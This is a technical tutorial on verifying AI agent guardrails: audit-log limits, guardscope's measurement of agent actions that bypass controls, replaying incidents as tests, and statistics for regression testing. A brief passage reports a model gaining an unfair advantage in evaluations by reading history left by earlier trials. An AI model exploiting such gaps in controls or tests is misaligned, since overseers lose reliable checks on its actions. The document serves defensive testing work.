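A valid chain shows that nobody has changed a record since the harness wrote it, but the record may have been false from the start. For example, the harness can write "block" even though the refund it tried to cancel goes through. The log also omits actions the harness never handled. Yuan and colleagues' firewall does not cover calls made outside the software it is attached to, and He and Yu's guarantees assume complete mediation, meaning that every change to the system passes through their checkpoint. The checkpoint's own log can't confirm that assumption.

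Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, treat decision records as claims and compare them with what the operating system observed. Their tool first reads a control's source code and predicts which of 15 routes from a model's decision to its effect the control can check. Then it tests the prediction on a running system. It replays a fixed set of 15 actions through a harness, with no language model involved, so every run attempts the same things. Meanwhile, a sensor in the kernel, the core of the operating system, records file operations, new processes and network connections. guardscope puts each action into one of three classes:

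- **Checked:** the action reached the control, which allowed or denied it.
- **Bypassed:** the action took effect without a decision from the control.
- **Prevented:** something other than the policy, such as a network filter, stopped the action.

Before the measurement begins, guardscope attempts one action that the policy must deny. It continues only if the control blocks the action and records the refusal. Without this check, a control that was still starting up would produce false "bypassed" results. The shop's test suite can do the same by first attempting a $900 refund and stopping unless the guardrail blocks and records it.

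guardscope does not accept a recorded denial as proof either. It confirms the denial only if the sensor found no sign of the action's effect. When the sensor is missing, guardscope still runs but labels its results self-reported and unverified.

Toyoda and colleagues tested eight arrangements of controls, using two real harnesses and products such as Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit. They found that a control checks only the actions that pass through the point where it is installed. One arrangement combined checks inside the harness with a gateway in front of the tool servers. Of the 15 actions tested, it checked all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions took effect without any policy decision. The gateway added information about actions the harness checks already covered, but it didn't cover any others. A control in the kernel could in principle reach almost every route, but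 the product they tested checked only seven of the 15 actions because it monitored only some kernel operations.

The 15 actions use only four of the 15 routes, so the results for the other eleven come from analysing the designs. guardscope measures coverage, not correctness, so a control that checks a $900 refund and wrongly allows it still counts as having checked it. The kernel sensor records no content, so it could detect a connection to the payment service but not tell a $40 refund from a $900 one.

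For refunds, the payment service's own list is a better independent source. The shop can compare it with the audit log every day:

| Audit log | Payment service | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "allow" or approval | one refund | the records agree |
| "block" | no refund | the block held |
| "block" | a refund | the block failed |
| no record | a refund | something bypassed the guardrail, or the log lost an event |
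| "allow" or approval | no refund | the payment failed or is still on its way |

The comparison must include the amounts and match each refund to a separate decision, or one approval could appear to cover two payments. Refunds that staff issue by hand will also lack a record, so the shop needs a way to identify them.

### OpenTelemetry's conventions

Many teams send their traces through OpenTelemetry, an open project that provides a common format for software monitoring. Its semantic conventions are agreed names for what a trace contains, so different tools can read the same data. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* lists the agent conventions as "Development", which means the names can still change. According to Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026), the project moved its generative AI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026, and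 that repository had no official release as of 21 August.

OpenTelemetry asks existing software that uses version 1.36.0 or earlier of its conventions to keep producing that version by default and to offer the newer names through a setting. Two services in one company may therefore use different names for the same thing. A team can avoid depending on either set of names by storing audit events in its own format, with the trace ID in each event. An investigator can then find the matching trace, and a change in the conventions won't break the audit tests.

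### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires logs for high-risk AI systems. These are systems used for certain listed purposes, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and systems in regulated products such as medical devices. The shop's refund agent is unlikely to count as high-risk, but an agent that screens job applicants generally would.

The European Commission's *Article 12*, part of its online guide to the Act, requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and to monitor it in use. The article lists required log fields only for remote biometric identification, and it does not mention hash chains. A system could therefore meet the wording of Article 12 with logs that would fail several of the tests above.

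The system's provider and the organisation that uses it must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, requires otherwise. *Article 19*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, sets out the provider's duty, and the European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the user's.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them:

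| System | Logging duties apply from |
|---|---|
| High-risk because of a listed use (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk as part of a regulated product (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |

A system on the market before its date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

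The technical standards are also unfinished. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft and that its European counterpart was open for comment. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry for the European draft, *prEN 18229-1*, lists the standard's publication date as 30 May 2027, about six months before the earlier of the two deadlines.

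To test the minimum retention period, the tester stores an event, moves a fake clock to one day short of six months, runs the job that deletes old records, and checks that the event is still there. When the job does delete records, the oldest remaining one refers to the digest of a deleted record. The job therefore has to save the digest of the last record it deleted, and `verify` has to start from that value, or the chain will appear broken after every clean-up.

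## Replaying recorded incidents as tests

An audit log can show that a shop paid a $900 refund for a $40 kettle, but not whether a repaired guardrail would stop the same refund next time. Suppose the model copied the order number, 900, into the refund amount, and the guardrail had no upper limit. A developer adds a limit and runs the agent again on the same ticket. The model now requests $40, so the rerun doesn't show whether the limit would block a $900 refund. If the model makes this mistake once in 200 runs, fifty reruns have a 22% chance of reproducing it.

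### Why a second run differs

Most model services pick each token (a word or part of one) partly at random. Setting the temperature to 0 makes the model always choose the most probable token, but the output can still change. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to the server's load. The server processes several users' requests in one batch, and the batch size can affect the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The order matters because computers round the results. In Python, `(0.1 + 1e20) - 1e20` gives 0, while `0.1 + (1e20 - 1e20)` gives 0.1. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model chooses. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes two runs at temperature 0 that matched for 93 tokens. Then the model wrote in one run that it would search for a class and in the other that it would check the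 source code, and the first tool calls differed.

When an agent repeats a task, the arguments of its tool calls vary more than its choice of tools. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times on each of 19 tasks at the usual temperature. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same input, so all the variation came from the models. On a scale where 1 means identical, the sequences of tools scored 0.87 and the arguments 0.69. Most of the differences in arguments were harmless, such as searching for "alice" instead of "Alice", but a refund guardrail depends on one of the arguments, the refund amount.

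A rerun can also reach the same answer through a different sequence of tool calls. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4 three times on each of 50 data problems. The model made the same decision all three times for 84% of the problems, but called the same tools in the same order for only 26%. For one problem, it decided to quarantine a record in all three runs but called the tool that alerts a person in only one.

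The agent's environment also changes between runs. By the time the developer reruns the kettle ticket, it already has a $900 refund on it. The original run may have included a database timeout and a retry. If the database answers at once during the rerun, the run has fewer steps and a fault in the retry code stays hidden. Even the date can affect the output. *Dating the Model* (2026), a study of dates hidden in system prompts, found that a model returned identical outputs across runs when the date stayed fixed.

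### Full and partial replay

Record and replay stores the model and tool replies from an incident so that a test can reuse them. In a full replay, every reply comes from the recording, and only the harness code runs. In a partial replay, chosen parts run live with new code, and the other replies come from the recording. A partial replay is like a test with a scripted model, but the script comes from a real failure.

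One way to record an incident is to capture the agent's network traffic. *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) describes a proxy that sits between the agent and every outside service, stores the traffic, and replays it with no outgoing connections. All 250 replays reproduced their recordings. But a proxy doesn't record anything that happens inside the agent's process, such as a memory lookup or a guardrail written in code.

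*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) presents a tool that records inside the program instead. The developer marks each function that calls the model, calls a tool or chooses the next step; these marked functions are called boundaries. Each time the program crosses a boundary, Chronicle stores the input, the output, and details such as the model version. It labels the record with the boundary's name and a count, so three model calls in a loop are labelled `agent[1]`, `agent[2]` and `agent[3]`. Recording takes about 23 microseconds per crossing, which is negligible compared with a model call.

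During a replay, the *k*-th crossing of a boundary gets the *k*-th recorded reply. If new code calls the model a third time and the recording has only two replies, Chronicle raises an error, because any third reply would be invented. It also raises an error if the new code makes fewer calls than the recording contains, since the program has taken a different path than it did in the incident. The check covers only boundaries that use recorded replies, and it counts calls separately for each name, so it still passes if new code swaps the order of two tools but calls each as often as before.

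Chawla and Koul's talk *Your Agent Failed in Prod. Good Luck Reproducing It* (2026) gives the example of a stockbroker's agent. A customer asks it to sell about $1,000 of stock. The planning model puts 1000 in the field for the number of shares, and at $190 a share the tool sells $190,000 of stock. The broker's system reports success, because 1,000 shares is a valid order. The fix is a guardrail in the order tool that rejects orders above a cap.

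| Step | Recorded run | Full replay | Partial replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| `agent[1]`, the planning model | requests 1,000 shares | recorded reply | recorded reply |
| `place_order[1]`, the order tool | sells 1,000 shares | recorded reply | the new code runs |
| `agent[2]`, the model that writes the answer | confirms the sale | recorded reply | runs live |
| Outcome | $190,000 sold | "sold", with or without the guardrail | the guardrail blocks the order |

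A full replay can't test this repair, because it returns the order tool's recorded reply, which shows a completed sale, without running the new code. It can still test the code that runs between the recorded replies, such as a parser that turns the model's reply into a tool call.

Live parts of a replay have real effects. If the guardrail in the partial replay were faulty, the tool would sell the shares again, so the test needs a sandbox or a spy tool. In the shop's case, the guardrail is in the harness and the refund tool can be a spy:

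```python
def test_recorded_900_dollar_refund_is_blocked():
    incident = load_recording("order-number-as-amount.json")
    request = incident.model_replies[0]
    assert (request.tool, request.amount) == ("refund", 900)
    refund = SpyTool("refund")
    model = ScriptedModel([request, final_text("I could not do that.")])
    agent = build_agent(model=model, tools=[refund],
                        ticket_history=incident.ticket_history)
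    agent.run(incident.customer_message)
    assert model.replies_left == 0
    assert refund.calls == []
```

The helper names are invented. `ticket_history` restores the ticket to its state before the incident. Otherwise, the guardrail might block the refund because of the $900 already paid. The test uses only the model's first recorded reply. The second reply told the customer that the money was on its way, which makes no sense after a block, so the tester wrote a replacement. Before merging the fix, the developer should run the test against the old guardrail and confirm that it fails.

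### Mutation testing on six incidents

Mutation testing checks whether tests detect faults. A program makes many copies of the code, called mutants, each with one small deliberate fault, such as `>` changed to `>=` or a condition reversed. A test kills a mutant if its result on the mutant differs from its result on the correct code. A mutant survives if no test kills it.

Chawla and Koul applied this to six incidents, including the share sale, a refund based on an order number, and an email sent to too many people. In each, an unguarded tool did something unsafe and a guarded version prevented it. The partial replays failed on all six unguarded tools and passed on the guarded versions and on versions with harmless edits. Tests that used recorded replies at every boundary failed on all three versions, because each one received the recorded unsafe result.

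The guarded tools produced 192 mutants. Partial replay killed 51 of them, and replay with every boundary recorded killed none, since no mutant ever ran. The 141 survivors fall into two groups:

| Mutants | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Killed by partial replay | 51 | the guardrail no longer blocks the recorded order |
| Survived: same behaviour on the recorded input | 110 | `>` becomes `>=`, but the recorded amount is far above the limit |
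| Survived: different output that the test ignores | 31 | the status label changes, but the tool still blocks |

Every survivor still blocks the recorded unsafe action. In the group of 110, the guardrail makes the same decision on the recorded input as the correct code does. In the group of 31, only the output changes. If the 110 are left out, because no test built from these recordings could kill them, partial replay killed 51 of 82, or 62%.

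A mutant that passes a recorded test can still be dangerous on other inputs. If a mutant raised the shop's upper limit from $500 to $800, the recorded $900 refund would still be blocked and the test would pass, but a $700 refund would go through. A recording covers only one amount, so the team still needs test cases at $500.00 and $500.01. Recorded incidents are more useful for finding mistakes that no tester thought of, such as an order number in the amount field.

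The study demonstrates the method more than it measures how many faults the method finds. Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, the guardrails and the tests together, and each incident has only three steps, with no loops or retries. The models were simulated and always gave the same reply. Full replay matched the recording in all 20 repetitions, but that would be more impressive if the recording came from a real model.

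Chronicle also can't reproduce some of the faults described in earlier sections. It doesn't record parallel tool calls, so it can't reproduce two refunds that race each other. Replays don't raise the exceptions that tools raised in the original run, so a payment timeout that led to a double refund would need a hand-written test. And if the developer forgets to mark a function that reads the clock or a database, it runs live in every replay.

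### Running a new policy over old runs

A team can see what a policy change would do without replaying the agent. It can take the tool calls from stored runs, give each one to the new guardrail with the history up to that point, and list the calls whose verdict changes.

Cloud providers already do this for access rights. Google Cloud's *Policy Simulator for allow policies* takes the access attempts of the last 90 days and evaluates them under both the current policy and the proposed one. Using the current policy as the baseline, rather than the original outcomes, keeps the effects of other changes made during the 90 days out of the comparison. The shop could use the same method before lowering its approval threshold from $100 to $50. It would see which additional refunds would need a person's approval, and could check whether its staff can handle that many reviews.

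The method can also estimate what an agent did wrong before it had a guardrail. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, wrote a policy in Lean 4, a language for programs and machine-checked proofs, and ran it over 1,390 stored runs. In those runs, five fairly small Qwen models had served simulated customers of a shop, an airline and a phone company without a guardrail. At least 33 calls that had changed data, in 28 runs (2%), broke the policy. In 17 of them, the agent had skipped a required earlier step, such as identifying the customer. Another 14 did not fit the state of the order or account at the time, and 3 were prohibited outright (one call counts in two groups). The agents also made 312 calls that didn't fit the tools they had, but none of those took effect.

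The true number is probably higher than 33, because the stored runs aren't enough to determine whether a customer had agreed to a change. LeanGuard accepts only a confirmation tied to the exact call, and the unguarded runs contain no such records. When LeanGuard ran live, it stopped 338 changes that lacked the customer's confirmation. A replay should therefore be able to return "unknown" as well as "allow" and "block". Google Cloud reports unknown results separately, with the reason for each.

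The first replay should use the old policy on guarded runs, to check that the stored data is complete. When Sankar and colleagues did this, the replay reproduced all 7,720 live decisions. If the shop's replay allowed a refund that the same version of the guardrail had blocked, the recording must lack something the guardrail reads, such as earlier refunds on the ticket.

Replaying old runs can also reveal rules that block too much. *NOMOS* describes a telecom policy that told agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. A language model turned this into a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, the opposite of the policy. The rule passed every structural check, but it would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in stored successful runs. The same condition would have refused none of 44 calls to a different tool, which reactivates a phone line.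 The replay should therefore report results for each combination of rule and tool, or the developer might delete a rule that is wrong for only one tool.

A team can also use stored verdicts to try a stricter threshold without running any model. *AgentPolicyForge* did this for a guardrail that grades each call by severity. Blocking at a lower grade reduced the attack success rate from 19.6% to 3.2%, but the share of harmless tasks with a blocked call rose from 3.6% to 14.6%.

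### What happens after the block

A replay can show which call the new policy would have stopped, but not what the agent would have done next. In the recording, the model's next reply followed a successful refund. If the policy had blocked the refund, the model would have been responding to a rejection message instead.

In live runs, agents responded differently to a denial depending on the message they received. Sankar and colleagues tracked the agent's next attempt at the same action after 1,613 denials. When the agent was told only that the call had not run, it made the same call and was denied again after 30% of denials. This fell to 22% when the message also named the broken rule and gave a hint. Agents met the missing requirement and then repeated the call successfully after 7% of denials with the fuller message and 4% with the shorter one.

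The number of blocked calls in a replay is a poor guide to how much work a policy would prevent. In successful airline runs, the rules in *NOMOS* would have blocked 31 of 43 flight changes, often because the agent made two changes after the customer had confirmed once. But when the rules ran live, agents could ask for another confirmation, and they completed 47.6% of tasks on a single attempt, compared with 39.2% without the rules. That difference may be due to chance, but the rules clearly did not prevent most of the work agents could do without them.

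Calls recorded after one that the new policy would have blocked also need care. Suppose a stored run contains a $900 refund that the policy would block, followed by a valid $40 refund on the same ticket. If the replay includes the $900 in the ticket's running total, it will wrongly block the $40 too. The replay should count only refunds that the new policy would have allowed. Even then, nobody knows whether the agent would have requested the $40 after a block. *AgentPolicyForge* avoids this question by stopping each stored run just before its first blocked call, the last point at which the recording is certain to match what the agent would have done.

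### When to renew a recording

A recording of an incident can outlast the model that caused it. The test checks whether the guardrail stops a $900 refund, and that question stays the same when the shop changes its model or rewords its prompt. Other changes do make a recording out of date:

| Change | What to do with the recording |
|---|---|
| New model version or reworded prompt | keep it |
| The refund tool now takes cents | convert 900 to 90000 |
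| The harness makes an extra model call before the refund | add the missing reply, or record again |
| The policy now permits the recorded action | change the expected result, or remove the test |

Changed units are easy to miss because the number of calls stays the same. If a tool switches from dollars to cents, the guardrail would treat a recorded value of 900 as $9.00 and correctly allow it, so the test would fail even though the guardrail works. Converting an incident by hand is usually better than recording it again, because a new recording would require the model to repeat its mistake.

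Some tools are stricter about when a recording still matches. Bernstein, a tool that runs agents, returns a stored reply only if the model, prompt, provider, temperature and token limit all match, according to its documentation page *deterministic replay*. This suits a test that should detect any change in the prompt, but it is too strict for an incident test, which would break after every prompt edit, or the next day if the prompt contains the date. Bernstein also has a setting that calls the live model when no stored reply matches. Tests should leave it off, because otherwise their results will again depend on the live model's reply.

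### Keeping personal data out of the test

A recording contains the customer's message, the order and every tool argument. A test suite is a bad place for this data because many developers can read it, and version-control systems such as Git keep deleted files in the project's history. Chronicle therefore removes sensitive values before it stores anything, but keeps the structure that the tests rely on.

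Each real address in a recording needs its own invented address, used consistently throughout. If the incident was an email to a stranger and the software replaces every address with `[REDACTED]`, the recipient will match the customer on the ticket, so a correct guardrail will allow the email and the test will fail. Replacing values with digests would keep them distinct, but a guardrail can't use a digest to compare an amount with $500. Relatedly, Khatchadourian notes that a digest can reveal that a value changed but not what it changed to.

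Names in free text are harder to find than names in fixed fields. Since the model's replies are already recorded, the tester can usually replace the customer's whole message with an invented one such as "My kettle arrived broken", unless the guardrail under test reads the message. After these replacements, the test must still fail on the old guardrail. If it passes, the replacements have removed whatever caused the incident.

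## Regression when the model's behaviour varies

A single failure in a replayed incident shows a fault, but trials with a live model are harder to interpret. Suppose the shop's agent resolves 46 of 50 test tickets, then resolves 43 after somebody rewords the prompt. The new prompt may be worse, but even with no change, the agent would resolve at least three fewer tickets on the second run about one time in five.

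*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* measured this variation in coding agents. Twelve combinations of model, harness and temperature each attempted the same 500 tasks ten times. Within each combination, the best and worst scores differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points.

### A fall in the success rate

For something that succeeds with a probability, a regression is a fall in that probability by more than a stated margin. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, uses this definition, which in symbols is

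*p*₁ < *p*₀ − δ

where *p*₀ is the old version's success rate, *p*₁ the new version's, and δ the margin. If the old agent resolves 90% of tickets and the margin is 5 points, a new rate of 87% is not a regression and a rate of 84% is. Nobody knows either rate exactly, because trials give only estimates.

*AgentDevel* (2026) counts every example that passed before and fails now as a regression. This works for scripted tests but not for live trials. If an agent resolves each of 100 tickets 90% of the time, a second run of the same agent will produce about nine new failures (100 × 0.9 × 0.1) and about nine new successes.

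Small permitted drops can add up. If each release may score 2 points lower than the one before, ten releases can take the agent from 90% to 70%. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, suggest comparing every release with one fixed reference, or keeping a running total of the losses. They also point out that an average can rise while one group of cases gets worse, so the shop should track refunds separately from questions about delivery.

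### Flaky tests and faulty graders

A flaky test passes on some runs and fails on others with no change to the code, often because of timing or leftover data. Bhardwaj cites research that attributes 2–16% of test failures in large software projects to flaky tests. If the scripted $900 test fails once in fifty runs, the cause is either a fault in the test or a race condition in the harness, which could cause a real refund to be paid. The team should find the cause instead of accepting a 98% success rate. Some variation is normal in a live trial, so the trial's result is a success rate.

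The grader, which is the code, model or person that decides whether a trial succeeded, can also be at fault. Anthropic describes a benchmark on which Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42%. The grader rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…", and some tasks were ambiguous or impossible to reproduce exactly. After the team fixed these faults and used a less restrictive harness, the score rose to 95%.

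When a score falls, the team can look for the cause by running the old version again and by applying the current grader to the old version's stored transcripts.

| Cause of the fall | Old version, run again today | Old transcripts, graded again |
|---|---|---|
| The new version is worse | scores as before | score as before |
| A tool, its data or the test machine has changed | scores lower | score as before |
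| The grader has changed | scores lower | score lower |

Neither check finds a grader that has been wrong from the start, so somebody has to read a sample of transcripts.

A grader that makes random errors can hide part of a regression. Suppose it rejects 5% of good results and accepts 10% of bad ones. An agent with a true success rate of 90% then scores 86.5%, and one with a true success rate of 80% scores 78%. The measured drop is 8.5 points, although the true drop is 10.

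### At least one success, or all of them

Two measures describe repeated tries. pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* tries succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all *k* succeed. If each try succeeds 75% of the time and the tries are independent, three tries give

pass@3 = 1 − 0.25³ = 98%

pass^3 = 0.75³ = 42%

pass@k suits a coding assistant whose user can run it three times and keep the version that works. Repeated safety needs pass^k, because a correct block on Tuesday doesn't bring back the $900 that went out on Monday.

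Success rates differ between tasks, so a team has to calculate these measures for each task and then average them. If one ticket always succeeds and another succeeds half the time, the average success rate is 75% and the average pass^3 is (1 + 0.125) / 2 = 56%. Cubing the average success rate would give 42%, which is too low.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* reports that one coding agent solved 34.4% of tasks on a single try, 52.9% at least once in five tries, and 15.5% in all five. If the agent had a 34.4% chance of solving each task on every try, the last two figures would have been 88% and 0.5%. The agent evidently solves some tasks reliably and fails others almost every time.

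The paper estimates pass^k for a task from *m* trials with *c* successes as the share of all possible groups of *k* trials in which every trial succeeded. With 8 successes in 10 trials and *k* = 3, 56 of the 120 groups contain only successes, which gives 47%. Cubing the observed 80% would give 51%, but this shortcut overestimates pass^k on average.

### What a run without a miss shows

Suppose a guardrail blocks every forbidden call in *n* independent trials. If its true miss rate is *p*, the probability of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the miss rate at which a clean run would have a probability of only 5%:

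(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive this limit for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. When *p* is small, the limit is about 3/*n*, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*.

| Forbidden calls, all blocked | 95% upper limit on the miss rate |
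|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 48 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The AEGIS firewall's result of 48 blocks in 48 attempts is therefore compatible with a miss rate anywhere from 0 to 6%. Carter and Woolson also use the formula in reverse to calculate how many trials a test needs. To support a claim that the miss rate is at most 1%, a team needs 299 trials without a miss. If the team decides in advance to tolerate one miss, it needs 473.

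The formula assumes that the trials are independent and that they represent the calls the guardrail will face. Near-duplicate cases are not independent. Suppose 48 test cases consist of six forbidden requests, each in eight wordings, and the guardrail always gives all eight wordings the same verdict. The team then has only six independent results, which raises the upper limit from 6% to 39%. An amount limit in code always gives the same result for the same amount, so testing it with the $900 request 299 times provides no more evidence than testing it once.

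Trials can also depend on each other in less visible ways. Zhang and colleagues mention test items that share a document or a writer. Bhardwaj notes that some model providers store replies and return them for identical inputs, which makes the agent look more consistent than it is. Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some tasks by reading the history that earlier trials left in a code repository. Each trial should start from a clean state, and the team should calculate the limit using the number of groups of related cases, not the number of single cases.

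As for the second assumption, 299 blocked refund requests in English don't support any limit on the failure rate for requests in Polish. Even a representative sample is worthless if the test can't detect a miss. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thorough the detection was whenever a study reports no harmful events. For example, a spy tool that records only finished calls could show 299 clean trials even if unfinished calls had issued refunds.

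### How many trials a comparison needs

Suppose the shop wants to detect a fall from 90% to 80% in the share of tickets the agent resolves. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed and a 10% chance of missing a fall of this size. The test is one-sided because the shop is looking only for a fall.

If the old rate of 90% is known, only the new version needs trials. Over *n* trials, the observed rate of an unchanged agent varies around 90% with a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1 / *n*) = 0.3/√*n*. For an agent that has fallen to 80%, the standard deviation is 0.4/√*n*. The threshold for an alarm must be 1.645 standard deviations below 90%, to keep false alarms to 5%, and 1.282 standard deviations above 80%, to keep misses to 10%. Both distances have to fit into the 10 points between the rates:

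1.645 × 0.3/√*n* + 1.282 × 0.4/√*n* = 0.10

This gives *n* ≈ 101, so about 100 trials are enough. The check raises an alarm if the agent resolves less than about 85% of the tickets.

Usually the old rate is itself an estimate, and the team has to run both versions. The difference between two estimates varies more than one estimate does, and the number rises to about 217 trials per version. Smaller falls need many more:

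| Fall to detect | Trials of the new version, old rate known | Trials per version, both measured |
|---|---|---|
| 90% to 80% | about 100 | about 217 |
| 90% to 85% | about 360 | about 750 |
| 90% to 88% | about 2,100 | about 4,200 |

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* arrives at a similar figure from its own data. To detect a difference of 2 points, it recommends running the 500 tasks about nine times for each agent, or 4,500 trials per agent. Grading errors increase the number of trials needed. With the unreliable grader described above, detecting the fall from 90% to 80% takes about 345 trials per version.

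Running both versions on the same tickets can reduce the number of runs needed to compare them, because differences in ticket difficulty then largely cancel out.

Bhardwaj's formula for two versions gives 215, almost the same as the figure in the table. But AgentAssay reports a regression only if the observed fall is both statistically significant and at least δ, here 10 points. When the true fall is exactly 10 points, the observed fall is smaller than that about half the time, so the rule catches at most about half of such regressions, not the 90% that Bhardwaj claims to prove.

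With too few trials, finding "no significant fall" is only weak evidence that the new version is no worse. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the true fall is 20 points, the margin is 5 points and the standard error is 10 points. A rule that releases the new version unless the fall is significantly larger than the margin would release it 56% of the time. A non-inferiority test, which requires evidence that the fall is smaller than the margin, would release it 0.08% of the time.

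The stricter test needs a lot of data. Zhang and colleagues also tried it on small networks that recognise handwritten digits, with only 35 to 37 test images per digit. The test rejected every proposed update, including some that were slightly more accurate on average than the network they would replace.

### When an unchanged agent fails the suite

Large suites have the opposite problem. Suppose each of a suite's 200 live cases succeeds 99.5% of the time. The chance that all succeed in one run is 0.995²⁰⁰, or 37%. If the team requires every case to succeed, an unchanged agent fails the suite in 63% of runs, and developers will soon learn to ignore the failures.

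One remedy is to judge the total number of failures in a run. An unchanged agent has one failure per run on average and four or more in only about 2% of runs, so four failures would be a reasonable threshold for an alarm. However, a case that has stopped working altogether adds just one failure to the total, so the alarm would miss it in about 92% of runs. The team can cover this gap by running each failed case another 20 times and judging it on those trials alone. A case that still succeeds 99.5% of the time has about a 0.5% chance of failing two or more of the 20, while a broken case will fail all of them.

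Statistical tests on many groups of cases produce false alarms in the same way. If a team compares 50 scenarios and accepts a 5% false-alarm rate for each, an unchanged agent triggers at least one alarm in 92% of runs, assuming the scenarios are independent. The usual correction is to require stronger evidence from each comparison as the number of comparisons grows. AgentAssay uses a version called the Holm-Bonferroni correction.

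This correction reduces false alarms but misses more real regressions. In one of Zhang and colleagues' simulations, a harmful update made one of 32 groups of cases worse by slightly more than the permitted margin. When the check looked for significant harm and used the correction, the update passed in 99.7% of trials. It passed in only 2.6% when every group had to pass a non-inferiority test. This second approach needs no correction for the number of groups, because a harmful update has to pass in the group it has damaged.

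### Stopping early, and the verdict "inconclusive"

If the new version fails its first ten tickets, running another 90 is a waste. But a team can't simply apply an ordinary test after every trial and stop when it shows a regression, since each look is another chance of a false alarm. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test solves this with stopping limits that allow for the repeated looks. It keeps a running score of how much better the results fit a bad rate than a good one:

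```python
from math import log

def sequential_test(run_trial, good=0.90, bad=0.80,
                    false_alarm=0.05, missed=0.10, max_trials=200):
    pass_at = log(missed / (1 - false_alarm))       # about -2.25
    fail_at = log((1 - missed) / false_alarm)       # about +2.89
    score = 0.0
    for n in range(1, max_trials + 1):
        if run_trial():
            score += log(bad / good)                # about -0.12
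        else:
            score += log((1 - bad) / (1 - good))    # about +0.69
        if score <= pass_at:
            return "pass", n
        if score >= fail_at:
            return "fail", n
    return "inconclusive", max_trials
```

A success lowers the score by 0.12, because successes are slightly more likely at a 90% success rate than at 80%. A failure raises it by 0.69, because failures are twice as likely at 80%. One failure cancels about six successes. The test passes an agent whose first 20 trials all succeed and rejects one whose first five all fail.

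The test takes about 54 trials on average by Wald's formula, whether the true rate is 90% or 80%. That is roughly half the 100 trials that a fixed test against a known baseline needs. Bhardwaj gives 52 and 34 for the same settings, but the formula in the paper gives about 54 for both.

The test takes longest when the true rate lies between the two, at around 85%, so it needs a maximum number of trials. If the score is still between the limits after the last trial, the verdict is "inconclusive". Tests of fixed size can also return this verdict. In AgentAssay, an agent with a required rate of 85% passes only if the whole 95% confidence interval lies at or above 85%, and fails only if the whole interval lies below it. An agent that succeeds in 45 of 50 trials has an interval from 79% to 96%, which is inconclusive. The verdict is the same for 90 successes in 100 trials, but the agent passes with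 180 in 200.

An "inconclusive" result is useful because the team knows to collect more evidence instead of reporting a pass or a failure that the data don't support. AgentAssay refers such results to a person. The release check determines whether they should stop a release.

### AgentAssay's 86%

Bhardwaj published AgentAssay in March 2026. Its evaluation included 7,605 trials on five models and cost $227. The main experiment compared ways of checking for regressions, using four of the models in online shopping, customer support and coding.

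| Method | Average trials per check | Cost saving | Reported detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail, fixed number of trials | 100 | none | 0% |
| Pass or fail, sequential test | 22 | 78% | 0% |
| Sequential test with behavioural fingerprints | 20 | 80% | 86% |
| Full system, using stored runs | 0 | 100% | 94% |

The 78% saving is close to the best case. The sequential test took 22 trials every time, as it would if every trial succeeded. An agent that sometimes failed would need more trials, and at a 90% success rate the saving would be closer to half.

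A behavioural fingerprint is a list of 14 numbers that describe a run, such as how often the agent used each tool, how many steps it took and how long its answer was. A statistical test then compares the average fingerprints of two sets of runs. Bhardwaj presents the 86% as the detection rate for changes that pass/fail testing misses completely.

But the success rate stayed at 100% throughout, so there was no regression by the paper's definition, and the pass/fail tests correctly reported none. The fingerprints detected differences in answer length, response patterns and step structure. The paper does not describe any deliberate change to the agents, and it says that experiments with induced regressions are still in preparation. Without a known change, there is no way to tell how many of the alarms were false.

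The paper's numbers are also inconsistent. The detection rate with fingerprints is 86% in one place and 79% in another, and the full system's rate is 94% or 98%. The zero-cost row can't describe a check on a new version, because the paper explains that a new version has no stored runs to analyse.

*LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) used a more informative design, in which the regressions were known in advance. It planted them in the prompts of two systems that handle support tickets, then checked whether its release thresholds caught them. One altered prompt cut the share of policy-compliant results by 97 percentage points in one system and 93 in the other, and both systems failed the check. A milder change, which cut the share by 8 and 2 points, also failed. The large falls would be hard to miss, and the 2-point fall could be chance unless the number of cases was large.

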